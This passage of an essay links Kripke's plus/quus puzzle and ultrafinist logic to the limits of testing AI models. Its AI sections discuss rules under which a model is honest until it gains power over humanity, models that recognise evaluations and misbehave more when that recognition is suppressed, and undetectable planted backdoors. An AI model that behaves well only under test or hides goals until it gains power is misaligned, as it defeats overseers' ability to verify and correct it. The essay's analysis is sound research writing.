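Kripke's other objection was that people are also disposed to make mistakes. The network that Lan and colleagues trained to match a's with b's went wrong at n = 73. It may have made an error in following the intended rule, or it may have correctly followed a rule that changes at 73. The weights explain why the output changed, but whether the change is an error depends on the specification, which people write.

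Kripke's own solution was that an answer is right if it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly traces the norms of language to its social function. Barman and colleagues add that a benchmark is only a fixed record of this practice, which determines which answers are right without showing what produces them. For a tester, Kripke's puzzle therefore becomes a version of the oracle problem. People agree about 68 + 57, but they may not agree about whether an instruction to protect a patient's privacy allows a model to warn the patient's sister, and perhaps nobody had an answer until the case came up.

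Barman and colleagues also report that models trained on addition were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed beyond them. Six remedies from earlier work extended the range without removing the collapse. They regard this as what the plus/quus problem predicts, but it does not follow from Kripke's argument, because his sceptic would raise the same doubt about a model that added correctly at every length anyone had tried. The collapse is ordinary evidence that these models had not learned addition.

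As a remedy, they propose testing whether models can form general rules. They used 214 school maths problems, each paired with a variant that has the same structure but a different story and numbers. They asked models to write down the general function behind a problem and then apply it to the variant's numbers. Success on 214 problems is still a finite record, but a person can check a formula once and then compute from it without the model.

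### Arvan's argument from infinitely many rivals

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, has used these puzzles to argue that nobody can reliably align a large language model, meaning make it act in accordance with human values. His 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society* argues roughly as follows:

1. Language models are so complex that researchers must work out what they have learned largely by observing their outputs and internal activity.
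2. For every aligned function that fits these observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit equally well, since each can match the aligned one until some later time or condition.
3. Observation therefore cannot reliably establish that a model, or any part of one, has learned a particular function.
4. However much evidence there is, a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned.

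Arvan gives a simple example of rival rules in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. One rule is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and to lie after that. No model took power on that date, but the argument also works with a later one. Arvan applies it to interpretability research too, where a researcher who identifies a concept inside a network from its activity so far has not shown how that part of the network will behave later.

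His first premise is false for small networks, because verification tools can deduce their behaviour from the weights. It is largely true of today's language models, though the argument doesn't show that it must stay true. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument by pointing out that observations of gravity so far also fit theories in which it stops working in some future year. One commenter replied that, by this reasoning, we couldn't ensure that even a circuit for dividing numbers works. Intel spent $475 million recalling faulty Pentium processors in 1994 and then turned to formal verification. According to the commenter, it had not needed another major recall for a design mistake in the 30 years since. This is a good counterexample to the general argument, but it is less reassuring about language models, because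 honesty has no exact specification like the one for division.

The second premise overstates the number of rival rules. Arvan writes that users could give a model "uncountably" many prompts, but a deployed model accepts only finitely many. It can also represent only finitely many functions. A trillion 16-bit weights have 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible settings, or about 10 to the power of 4.8 trillion. There are vastly more ways to assign a next token to each of the 10^5,000,000 prompts that fit in the context window, so the model could not have learned most of the rival rules a philosopher can define.

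This correction does not help a tester much, because the finite number of candidates is still enormous. A tester cannot count on a one-token answer to cut that number by more than a factor of 100,000, so narrowing the candidates to a single setting of the weights could take about a trillion well-chosen answers. Someone who has the weights already knows the setting, but still does not know what the model does on inputs that nobody has run.

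A model with fixed weights has no clock, so it will behave in 2030 exactly as it does today unless its prompt contains the date or some clue to it. A rule that changes on a certain date must therefore be a rule about prompts that indicate the date. Testers can write such prompts now, whereas nobody can examine the emeralds of 2031 in advance. So the most troublesome rivals are those that depend on conditions testers cannot imitate convincingly, or on later changes to the weights or to the system's stored memory.

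### Why the number of rivals does not settle their probability

Arvan's conclusion that misalignment is far more likely does not follow from the number of misaligned functions. It would follow if each of these functions were about as probable as the aligned one, but infinitely many functions cannot all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1.

Suppose a tester gives a probability of 1/2 to "honest every day" and divides the other half among rules that first lie on day k, with the rule for day k getting

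1/2 × 1/(k(k + 1))

The prior probabilities of the rival rules add up to 1/2. After n honest days, the tester can eliminate every rule under which the model lies on one of those days, and the remaining rivals have a total prior probability of 1/2 × 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model is honest every day is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 honest days this is 99.9%, although infinitely many rivals still fit everything the tester has seen.

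A different prior gives a less reassuring result. Suppose the tester gives 50% to "always honest", 30% to "honest until it has real power" and 20% to rules that ordinary tests would expose. Enough tests eliminate the last group, which leaves 62.5% for "always honest" and 37.5% for the rule about power. Further tests don't change these percentages, because both rules predict the same honest answers. Arvan is right that no test can distinguish rules that agree on every test. But the 37.5% depends on the 30% the tester started with, and the tester needs a reason for that 30% besides the number of rival rules.

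Gyges, *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about AI to an argument made by creationists, who count the possible forms of a protein, argue that almost none of them work, and conclude that nature could not have found the working ones at random. Evolution does not draw proteins at random, and training does not draw functions at random either. A character in the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* points out that almost no programs speak fluent English, yet GPT-4 exists. This shows that rarity among all possible programs is a poor guide to what training will produce, but not that training will exclude the rival rules that matter most. Training corrects a model that gets English wrong because the training data contain a great deal of English, but it does not directly correct a rule that goes wrong only when the model really has power over humanity, because the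 data contain no such cases.

The argument would also count against trusting people and bridges. A friend who has been honest for 20 years might be following the rule "honest until next Tuesday", and a bridge might obey the laws of mechanics only until then. Arvan accepts the comparison with people, but says that societies use police, armies and social practices to reward good behaviour and deter bad, and that AI systems will need the same treatment. The evidence that deterrence works also comes from past cases, though, and "responds to deterrence until 2030" fits those cases equally well. So if observation cannot support a claim about alignment, the same is true of the claim that deterrence will work.

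The LessWrong question suggests a reason to treat bridges differently from language models. It may be safe to assume that nature follows simple rules, but the algorithms that train language models can have complex, unintended effects. That may be true, but it is a claim about how models acquire their rules, and researchers can look for evidence about it.

### Simplicity as an answer

Plus seems a better guess than quus because it is simpler. The principle of minimum description length makes this idea exact. Let |H| be the number of bits needed to describe a hypothesis H, and let |D:H| be the number needed to record the data D for someone who already has H. The principle is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total

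|H| + |D:H|

Plus and quus fit small sums equally well, so |D:H| is the same for both. Quus takes more bits to describe because its description must include 57 and 5. If it takes 20 extra bits, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, quus starts out about a million times less likely than plus.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compared minimum description length with the standard penalties on small networks that predict the next symbol in six artificial languages. They started with networks that solved each task perfectly, made random changes, and kept the versions that scored best. The standard penalties discourage large weights, but a small weight can still take many bits to write down. For example, 0.02234 (1,117/50,000) is smaller than 0.1 (1/10) but takes more bits.

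For strings of n a's followed by n b's, minimum description length kept the network at its original 139 bits, and the network scored within 0.1% of the best possible on a separate test set. The standard penalty on squared weights produced a 600-bit network that scored 11.4% worse than the best possible. With only a cap on size, the network scored 13.0% worse.

Selecting networks by minimum description length did not always keep the perfect rule. For a fragment of English and for strings with two kinds of nested bracket, the selected network was about half as long as the original and scored 2% worse than the best possible on the test strings. In the English task, it gave zero probability to a word that could correctly come next. The preference for simplicity led to a rival rule because a shorter rule fitted the training data about as well.

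Developers also do not train language models this way, because standard training needs an objective that changes smoothly, and description length changes in jumps. When Abudy and colleagues applied standard training to three of their perfect networks, the networks moved away from the perfect solution, with or without the usual penalties.

Simplicity also depends on the language of description. In a language that has a short word for quus and none for plus, plus takes longer to describe. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) examines a theory that gives a sequence of symbols a higher probability if shorter programs can produce it. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other by adding a fixed number of bits to each program. As a sequence grows, these extra bits become negligible per symbol. But a tester's evidence is always finite, and for any particular finite sequence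 the choice of language can make an arbitrarily large difference.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the method predicts well. The method mixes many predictors, giving each a weight w. The mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that a particular predictor gives it, so its total error in bits exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w). If the best predictor has a weight of one in a million, the mixture's total error is at most about 20 bits higher. This bound holds whether the weight reflects simplicity or something else.

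No computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. Given any such predictor, an adversary can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it. Every learner therefore needs assumptions that may turn out to be wrong.

A neural network's design and training largely determine which rules it can easily learn, so which rules are simple for it is partly an empirical question. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. They conclude that standard testing is not enough to assure safety, and that researchers need to understand how the structure of the data shapes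 the structure of the model.

Symmetry is a more exact way to exclude rivals. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) studies functions that turn one list into another and give the same result whether someone deletes certain items from the input or from the output. Reversing a list has this property. A rule that reverses lists of up to 40 items and copies longer ones does not. If someone deletes an item from a 41-item list before applying the rule, the other 40 come out reversed, but if they delete it afterwards, the 40 stay in their original order. For lists without repeats, what a function with this symmetry does to lists of one or two items determines what it does to all longer ones, because those results fix how often each item appears in the output and the order of any two. A tester who knew a model had the symmetry could therefore rule out every rival by testing very short lists. But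 the symmetry is a claim about how the model handles every input, so someone would have to prove it from the weights.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

An emerald cannot respond to whether someone examined it before 2030, which is a good reason not to worry about grue. A rival rule is a realistic possibility when a system can detect a feature that separates tests from real use, and there is some reason for its behaviour to depend on that feature. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software could detect the test and the company gained by cheating, which was enough to show the danger without counting every conceivable engine program.

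Arvan makes a better argument of this kind. He points out that language models can recognise tests and learn to reason strategically, and that a model with misaligned goals would do best to hide them. The strength of this argument depends on what a particular model can detect and what its training has rewarded, and researchers can investigate both.

Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". In 2025 Needham and colleagues measured it with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one random example of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That year, Nguyen and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B.

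In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic measured how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal representations associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This is more worrying than recognition alone, since a model could recognise every test and still behave the same way everywhere.

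More recent work makes measurements of evaluation awareness look less reliable. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) confirms that frontier models can often recognise evaluations, including ones that developers report in current system cards. It also finds that the choice of model used to generate the "real use" transcripts accounts for 11.25% of the variance in the measurements and can change the tested models' ranking. A question that reveals the ability in one model may get near-chance answers from another, so a low score may mean only that the researchers asked the wrong question. Counting a model's explicit remarks can also miss the ability, because *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes representing a test internally from mentioning it openly, and a model may do the former without the latter.

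Imperfect recognition of tests limits how much misbehaviour a model can keep out of them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, mistakes 10% of real prompts for tests, and misbehaves at some rate m on prompts it classifies as real. Its failure rate will be 0.1m in tests and 0.9m in use. The tests understate the rate in use by a factor of nine, but a million tests without a failure would still show, with 95% confidence, that this rate is below about 27 in a million. The bound would not hold for a model that misbehaves only when it is almost certain that a prompt is real. A model's average accuracy at recognising tests therefore matters less than whether some sign of real use never appears in tests.

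Testers can remove many such signs. They can replay real conversations instead of inventing scenarios, or change a feature they suspect and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But they cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to seize power. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls situations where rogue behaviour could succeed "dangerous inputs". Arvan makes a similar point about critical infrastructure, which testers have handed over to models only in simulation. Any detectable difference between the simulation and the real situation could lead a rival rule to produce different behaviour from the intended one.

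Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a malicious developer who trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no feasible amount of testing would find. A customer worried about this would learn more by finding out who trained the model and who could have interfered with it than by running more tests.

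## Ultrafinitism: whether numbers nobody could reach support definite claims

Kripke's sceptic accepts that any two numbers have a definite sum. Ultrafinitists, also called strict finitists, doubt that every claim about a number nobody could reach is definitely true or false, because they think mathematics should rest on what people can construct or verify in practice.

Columbia University's *Ultrafinitism* (2025), the announcement of a conference on the subject, gives an example. It asks whether there is a fact about whether this number is prime, even if nobody could ever find out:

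10^(10^(10+1)+1) + 1

The number has about 100 billion digits, but a short argument shows that it is not prime. The exponent, 10^11 + 1, is odd, and every odd power of 10 is one less than a multiple of 11 (for example, 1,000 = 91 × 11 − 1), so adding 1 gives a multiple of 11. A better example of a question too large to compute would be whether the number of primes below this number is odd or even. No known method could answer that within the 10^120 operations that Lloyd allows for the whole universe.

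### Three versions of the view

The most radical ultrafinitists hold that very large numbers do not exist. Their best-known spokesman is Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University. Quanta Magazine's *What Can We Gain by Losing Infinity?* illustrates his view with Skewes' number, e^(e^(e^79)), an early bound on where π(x) overtakes Li(x). Nobody has written it out in decimal form, so perhaps it is not a number at all. Zeilberger thinks mathematics would lose nothing worth having if it gave up infinity. He would replace the continuous number line with a "discrete necklace" of values separated by tiny gaps, and rewrite calculus in terms of the differences between those values. Someone who shares his view can still accept the argument about multiples of 11, but only as a correct manipulation of symbols.

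In a milder version of ultrafinitism, large numbers exist, but not every question about them has a definite answer. For example, there would be no fact about whether the number of primes below Columbia's number is odd or even.

Strict finitism, the version of ultrafinitism that philosophers have worked out most fully, changes the standard for accepting a claim. It starts from intuitionism, a school founded by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Intuitionists accept a statement only if someone could in principle verify it, and a number only if someone could in principle construct it. For them the number of primes below any given limit is definitely odd or even, because counting would eventually settle it. Yamada (2024), in *Wright's First-Order Logic of Strict Finitism*, describes strict finitism as the result of replacing "in principle" with "in practice". He also assumes that a statement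 is verifiable in principle exactly when some finite increase in people's resources would make it verifiable in practice. On that assumption, the two schools disagree about whether an increase that nobody could ever supply should count.

The restriction applies to proofs as well as numbers. To a strict finitist, an argument with 10^100 steps is not a proof, because nobody could check it. *A very short history of ultrafinitism* (Cherubin and Mannucci, 2011) therefore distinguishes the view from the ordinary study of finite structures, which freely uses infinite methods.

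### Where the numbers stop

The obvious challenge to ultrafinitists is to say which number is the last. The logician Harvey Friedman put a version of it to Alexander Yessenin-Volpin, the Soviet mathematician who shaped the modern view in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Quanta Magazine, Friedman asked whether 2^1 was a number, then 2^2, and so on towards 2^100. Yessenin-Volpin said yes each time but waited longer before each reply, and the conversation soon became interminable. If he had paused for 2^n seconds before accepting 2^n, the pause before 2^30 alone would have lasted 34 years, and he would have died long before reaching 2^100 without ever having rejected a number.

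Yessenin-Volpin also held that there is no uniquely defined series of natural numbers and that the principle of mathematical induction is circular, though Cherubin and Mannucci admit that his writings on this can be obscure. Induction is the principle that a statement holds for every number if it holds for 0 and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n. The usual justification is that anyone who doubts the statement for a particular n can start at 0 and apply the second premise n times. If n is 2^1000, that takes about 10^301 applications, far more than could have been carried out in the age of the universe. An ultrafinitist can therefore accept both premises and still reject the conclusion.

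In 1976, the Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson stopped believing in an infinite world of numbers. He too thought the usual account of the natural numbers was circular, because it defines them as whatever one can reach from 0 by adding 1 some number of times, and "some number of times" already relies on the idea of a number.

Nelson studied very weak systems of arithmetic, which lack full induction. In the weakest, nobody can prove that a + b always equals b + a. Exponentiation is not always possible either, so 100 and 1,000 might exist although 100^1,000 does not. Nelson took this weakness as a sign that ordinary arithmetic assumes too much, and hoped to derive a contradiction from its axioms. He once announced a proof, but other mathematicians quickly refuted it. Computer scientists now use related systems to study what efficient algorithms can prove. Cherubin and Mannucci think Nelson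 should have gone further, since he still allowed some induction.

### Wright's account of truth in practice

In 1982 the philosopher Crispin Wright sketched what logical words could mean to a strict finitist. His account, as Yamada explains it, begins with the states of information that a person or team could reach in practice. Each state consists of the numerals they have constructed and the equations they have checked. "If A, then B" holds if anyone who went on to verify A could, in practice, verify B. "Not A" holds if no feasible investigation would ever verify A.

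This changes the logic. Suppose a mathematician working alone could verify either statement A or statement B, but each would take 50 years of calculation. The mathematician would not live long enough to verify "A and B". Wright saw this as a threat to one of the most basic rules of logic, that two established statements can be joined with "and".

Under the meaning he gives to "not", if no feasible investigation could show that the number of primes below Columbia's number is even, and none could show that it is odd, then "it is not even" and "it is not odd" are both correct. A strict finitist can therefore make definite statements about the case, but they describe only what people can find out, not the primes.

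### Dummett's charge of incoherence

Michael Dummett, a philosopher sympathetic to intuitionism, argued in 1975 that strict finitism is incoherent. In his view, it commits its supporters to the idea that adding one never puts a number out of reach. His starting point was Wang's paradox:

- 0 is small.
- If n is small, then n + 1 is small.
- Therefore every number is small.

The paradox is a version of the sorites, the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. Both premises seem true, but the conclusion is false, since 27 billion is not small.

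*Strict Finitism Refuted?* (Magidor, 2007) divides Dummett's argument into two steps. The first is the claim that strict finitists must believe in a set of numbers that never ends and yet has an upper limit. Dummett's example is the set of "apodictic" numbers, where n is apodictic if an acceptable proof can have at least n steps. He thinks this set never ends because adding one step never makes a proof too long to check, yet has an upper limit because nobody could check a proof of 10^100 steps.

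Dummett then claims that such a set leads to a contradiction by the strict finitist's own standards. The strict finitist rejects induction, which would produce the contradiction immediately, and can reject a proof that goes up one number at a time from 1 to 2^100 as too long to check. Dummett therefore looks for a shorter proof.

Suppose people can check a proof of 1,000,000 steps but not one of 1,000,100. Call a number n "small" if people can check a proof of n + 100 steps. Then 1 is small, because people can check a proof of 101 steps, and if n is small, so is n + 1. Applying this rule about a million times shows that 1,000,000 is small, so people can check a proof of 1,000,100 steps, which contradicts the assumption. The argument has about a million steps, so by the same assumption it is short enough for the strict finitist to accept.

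### Magidor's two objections

Magidor first argues that adding one step to a proof can make it too long to check. It may be unclear whether any single grain turns sand into a heap, but if someone keeps adding grains to one side of a balance, a particular grain will tip it, however unlikely that seems of each grain beforehand. She thinks the length of a checkable proof is like the balance, because people's reading speed and lifespan set a limit, although nobody knows exactly where it is.

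Montesano Montessori (2019), in *On the Coherence of Strict Finitism*, replies that this limit is arbitrary. Mathematicians normally stop checking a proof before they collapse, so the limit might be much lower. If several generations could share the work, it might be much higher. In his view none of these limits captures what "can be checked in practice" means, so the phrase stays vague and Dummett can keep his premise. But Magidor's argument needs only that every precise reading has some limit, whether or not that limit is collapse. If every precise reading does, then on each one there is a point at which one more step matters.

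In her other objection, she accepts the premise but disputes the contradiction. Dummett's shorter way of deriving it requires two apodictic numbers whose sum is not apodictic, such as 1,000,000 and 100 in the example, but nobody knows of such a pair. People might be sure about proofs of up to a million steps and equally sure that a trillion is too many, but two numbers no larger than a million cannot add up to a trillion.

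Magidor argues that a strict finitist can reject a simple proof that such a pair exists. The proof starts with 1 and keeps doubling. Since 2^100 is not apodictic, one of the first 100 doublings must go from an apodictic number to one that isn't, and that apodictic number added to itself is the pair Dummett wants. Magidor replies that a strict finitist, like an intuitionist, accepts that something exists only if someone can produce it. She compares the argument to a proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2^√2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. Intuitionists reject this proof because it doesn't establish which case holds. The doubling argument likewise depends on every number on the list either being apodictic or not, and a strict finitist need not assume this about borderline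 cases.

Montesano Montessori thinks this objection mostly succeeds, but sees a small chance that Dummett's position could survive it. Researchers could find out how many steps mathematicians are willing to check in a day, and how many would make them collapse. If the second number were no more than twice the first, Dummett would have the pair he needs. Nobody has run this experiment, and a definition precise enough for it might also create the sharp limit that Dummett has to avoid.

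Dummett has a better reply, which needs no such experiment. If adding one never matters and p is apodictic, then p steps are enough to prove that 2p is apodictic too, without assuming that 2p either is or isn't apodictic. A strict finitist could object that after enough doublings the next p steps would be too many for anyone to carry out. But a different argument reaches the same conclusion without those steps.

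### Reaching 2^1000 in a thousand steps

Let F(x) mean that x is feasible, and assume that 0 is feasible and that F(x) always implies F(x + 1). Going up one number at a time takes 2^1000 steps to prove F(2^1000), which nobody could complete. Now define

J(x): for every y, if F(y) then F(y + x)

J(1) is the assumption that adding one preserves feasibility. If J(x) holds and y is feasible, then y + x is feasible. Applying J(x) again, to y + x, shows that y + 2x is feasible. This is true for every feasible y, so J(x) implies J(2x).

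Starting from J(1), a thousand doublings give J(2^1000). Setting y = 0 then gives F(2^1000). A person could write out the whole proof in a notebook.

A second definition shortens the proof further. Let K(x) mean that for every y, if J(y) then J(yx). The doubling rule just proved is K(2), and applying K(x) twice shows that K(x) implies K(x²). Squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024, which is larger than 2^1000.

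Magidor's second objection does not affect this proof, because the proof uses no induction, no assumption that a number must be either feasible or not, and no claim that something exists without a construction of it. A strict finitist who thinks 2^1000 is not feasible must therefore give up something else.

One option, which Magidor recommends in her first objection, is to give up the assumption that adding one to a feasible number always gives another feasible number. There is then a last feasible number on any precise reading of "feasible", though nobody can say what it is.

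Another is to restrict the use of lemmas, which are results proved once and then used repeatedly. Each doubling uses J(x) twice. If the student had to write out the proof of J(x) again each time, the proof of J(2) would use the original assumption twice, the proof of J(4) four times, and the proof of J(2^1000) 2^1000 times, so this last proof would again be too long to write. Logicians call the rule that permits lemmas "cut". Montesano Montessori notes that Magidor has also argued that a logic without cut would help strict finitists resist some versions of Dummett's argument.

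In ordinary first-order logic, giving up cut, the rule that lets proofs use lemmas, makes proofs longer but does not change what is provable. A strict finitist does not count a proof that is too long as a proof, so for them giving up cut does change what is provable. The restriction also makes sense because J(x) in effect guarantees that someone who has reached y can go on to reach y + x, and doubling x doubles the work required. But mathematicians use lemmas in almost every proof, so a general ban would rule out most of mathematics.

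### Contradictions nobody could reach

The logician Rohit Parikh suggested a different response in 1971. He added the predicate F to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and allowed induction only for statements that do not contain F. He then added an axiom that a certain enormous number is not feasible. The theory is inconsistent, because adding one enough times reaches that number, but Parikh proved that if the number is large enough, no short proof leads to a contradiction.

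The reason is easiest to see for proofs without lemmas. If such a proof applies the rule "if n is feasible, so is n + 1" to fewer than N values of n, where N is the number that the axiom declares infeasible, then there is some number j below N to which it never applies the rule. If "feasible" is read as "no larger than j", then 0 is feasible, N is not, and every use of the rule in the proof is correct, because the rule fails only at j. The proof therefore cannot establish a contradiction or anything false about ordinary numbers.

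Lemmas make proofs shorter, and rewriting a proof without them lengthens it to at most a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height depends on the length of the original proof. The axiom is therefore safe if N is larger than the tower for any proof that people could write. The doubling proof shows that 2^1000 is much too small.

Cherubin and Mannucci describe the result for the number T(1000), where T(0) = 1 and T(k + 1) = 2^T(k). The sequence begins 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next number has 19,729 digits. They write that any proof of a contradiction must be at least T(1000) long. This figure is too high. Let J₁(x) mean that for every y, if F(y) then F(y + 2^x). Like F, J₁ holds for 0, and whenever it holds for a number it holds for the next. J₂ can be defined from J₁ in the same way, then J₃ from J₂, and each definition adds another exponential,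 so about a thousand definitions are enough to reach T(1000). Even written out without abbreviations, the proof would have very roughly 2^1000 symbols, far fewer than T(1000). The theorem is unaffected, because it requires only that the number be large enough for the proofs in question.

Logicians normally regard an inconsistent theory as worthless, since every statement follows from a contradiction. An ultrafinitist can consistently reject that judgement of Parikh's theory, because its contradiction appears only at the end of a proof that nobody could write. If a number that nobody could reach does not exist, then neither does that proof. The theory still lacks a model, a structure in which all its axioms are true, and Cherubin and Mannucci regard this as the main gap in the subject.

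### Dean's models without a last feasible number

Dean (2018), in *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites*, argues that nonstandard models of arithmetic can fill this gap. They let us say that some number is not feasible without identifying which one.

Logicians can build a nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic by adding a new name, c, with the axioms that c is greater than 0, greater than 1, greater than 2 and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and some ordinary number satisfies those few, so no proof can reach a contradiction. By a standard theorem of logic, there is therefore a structure in which all the axioms are true. It contains the ordinary numbers, followed by further elements such as c that are larger than all of them but obey the same laws of arithmetic.

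If the ordinary numbers count as feasible and all others do not, then 0 is feasible, adding one to a feasible number always gives a feasible number, and c is not feasible. Wang's premises are all true, but the conclusion that every number is small does not follow. There is no last feasible number and no first infeasible one, since c − 1, c − 2 and so on are also larger than every ordinary number. Induction would rule this out, but, as in Parikh's theory, it doesn't apply to statements about feasibility.

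According to Yamada, Dean prefers to draw the line further up, so that some of the extra elements also count as feasible. Dean presents the approach as a general theory of vague words, such as "heap". It keeps ordinary logic and needs no degrees of truth. It also doesn't require the claim, made by some philosophers, that there is a sharp boundary between heaps and non-heaps that nobody can discover.

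The models show that the strict finitist's beliefs about feasibility can be consistent, contrary to Dummett's charge. But wherever the line between feasible and infeasible numbers falls, every number that anyone could name in ordinary notation counts as feasible, including 2^1000 and Skewes' number rounded to a whole number. The models therefore cannot represent Yessenin-Volpin's belief that even 2^100 is doubtful. They are also infinite structures, which a strict finitist would not accept, so they are better suited to explaining the view to outsiders.

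### Recent logics and limits

A standard 1980s reference work on constructive mathematics dismissed ultrafinitism, remarking that no satisfactory developments existed. Logicians have since produced several formal systems, but each departs from the original view in some respect.

*Overview of Strict Finitistic Logic* (Yamada, 2026) develops Wright's sketch into a full logic whose rules prove exactly what its semantics makes valid. In this logic, Wang's premises and the claim that some number is not practically constructible can all be true together. The usual rule that A and "if A, then B" give B holds only in a weaker form: someone who has verified A can conclude that B remains within reach, but verifying B may take further work. If people's resources can grow from one generation to the next, and every verifiable statement stays open to verification, part of the logic matches intuitionistic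 logic, as one would expect from adding resources to what can be done "in practice". However, Yamada's earlier paper treats the practically constructible numbers as if they were all the ordinary natural numbers, so it has the same difficulty with 2^100 as Dean's models.

*Consistent Ultrafinitist Logic* (Gajda, 2023) takes an approach closer to programming, in which every proof comes with an explicit upper bound on the number of steps it takes and on the size of its result. Gajda claims that this is the first consistent ultrafinitist logic. He cites an estimate that a computer the size of the Earth could have performed about 10^93 operations in the planet's lifetime, but he does not build that or any other limit into the logic. The bounds may grow as fast as the Ackermann function, which soon exceeds any tower of exponentials anyone could write down. A proof can therefore satisfy every rule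 and still carry a bound that no computer could ever reach, so whoever uses the logic has to decide which bounds are too large.

In *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) models thinkers as finite automata with limited processing speed, bandwidth and memory. He concludes that the size of the mathematical universe lies between 10^20 and 10^40, far below Parikh's classic bound of 10^(10^10). These figures are hard to believe as limits on how large a number can be, because people compute every day with numbers the size of RSA-2048, which has 617 digits. They are more plausible as limits on how many different things a mind could tell apart, since nobody could go through 10^40 numbers one by one.

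Gorbow and Linnebo (2026), in *Feasible constructivism*, avoid the question of where the numbers stop. They think the sorites paradox defeats strict finitism, and propose to identify "possible in practice" with what computer scientists call polynomial time. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Addition and multiplication qualify, but exponentiation does not, because even writing down the answer takes too long. For example, 1,000,000 has seven digits, while 2^1,000,000 has 301,030.

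Polynomial time gives a precise standard of feasibility that does not depend on anyone's lifespan, but it applies to methods, not to individual numbers. It also counts some hopeless methods as feasible. For example, a method that takes n^100 steps on an input of n digits runs in polynomial time, but it needs 10^100 steps on a ten-digit input.

### Whether the view deserves more attention

Most mathematicians reject ultrafinitism without much discussion. Joel David Hamkins, a set theorist at the University of Notre Dame, told Quanta Magazine that many of them find it preposterous, and he thinks its supporters' arguments will sound like "bluster" until those supporters agree on a formal theory. Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia, thinks people dismiss the view because developing it seems hopeless rather than because they have good arguments against it. The history of Dummett's argument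 supports Clarke-Doane, since Dummett showed that strict finitists cannot keep both ordinary logic and all their beliefs, but they have several options for what to give up.

Clarke-Doane organised the Columbia conference in April 2025. Its 15 talks included ones by Parikh, Wright, Zeilberger, Dean, Kornai and Hamkins, and the organisers announced that peer-reviewed papers would fill a two-volume special issue of *Philosophia Mathematica*. The physicist Sean Carroll spoke about whether the universe is infinite or "merely quite large". He told Quanta that the burden of proof is still on those who doubt infinity, and that it would be hard to remain an ultrafinitist if the physical world turned out to contain infinities. A finite universe would not so easily show that ultrafinitism is right. It would limit which numbers anyone could write down, but mathematics need not be about physical things.

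Hamkins has also worked on the missing theory. Ohio University's *Philosophy Department Colloquium* (2026) announced a talk in which he connects two approaches that disagree about whether adding one to a feasible number always gives a feasible number. He treats the realm of feasible numbers as something people can repeatedly enlarge. This can be pictured as a series of worlds, each containing the numbers up to some limit. The largest number in any one world has no successor there, but it has one in the next world. Whether adding one always gives a feasible number then depends on whether the question is about a single world or the whole series.

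Such a series has no privileged member, which suits those who think that feasibility depends on context. Cherubin and Mannucci compare it to the Greek word *murios*, the root of "myriad", which could mean either ten thousand or too many to count. Homer uses the word for an army as numerous as the leaves in season, but also for a rich man's ewes, which can have numbered a few hundred at most. Nobody needed to count the soldiers or the ewes, and counting either would have been difficult.

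The logician Vladimir Sazonov instead defends an absolute limit based on physics. Cherubin and Mannucci object that physicists might revise their estimate of how many particles the universe contains, and that logic should be able to account for such limits without depending on them. If they are right, "feasible" has no fixed meaning until someone says who is doing the work and with what resources, and neither does "testable" when applied to an AI model's inputs.

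## Where testing ends: testable in principle and testable in practice

"Testable" can mean that someone with unlimited time could run the tests, or that someone actually could. There are about 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, so a claim that a model behaves correctly on all of them is testable only in principle. Someone who thinks that isn't good enough could argue as follows:

- A claim about a model's behaviour has content only if someone could verify it in practice.
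- Nobody could in practice run the model on all 10^5000 prompts.
- The claim that the model behaves correctly on all of them therefore has no content.

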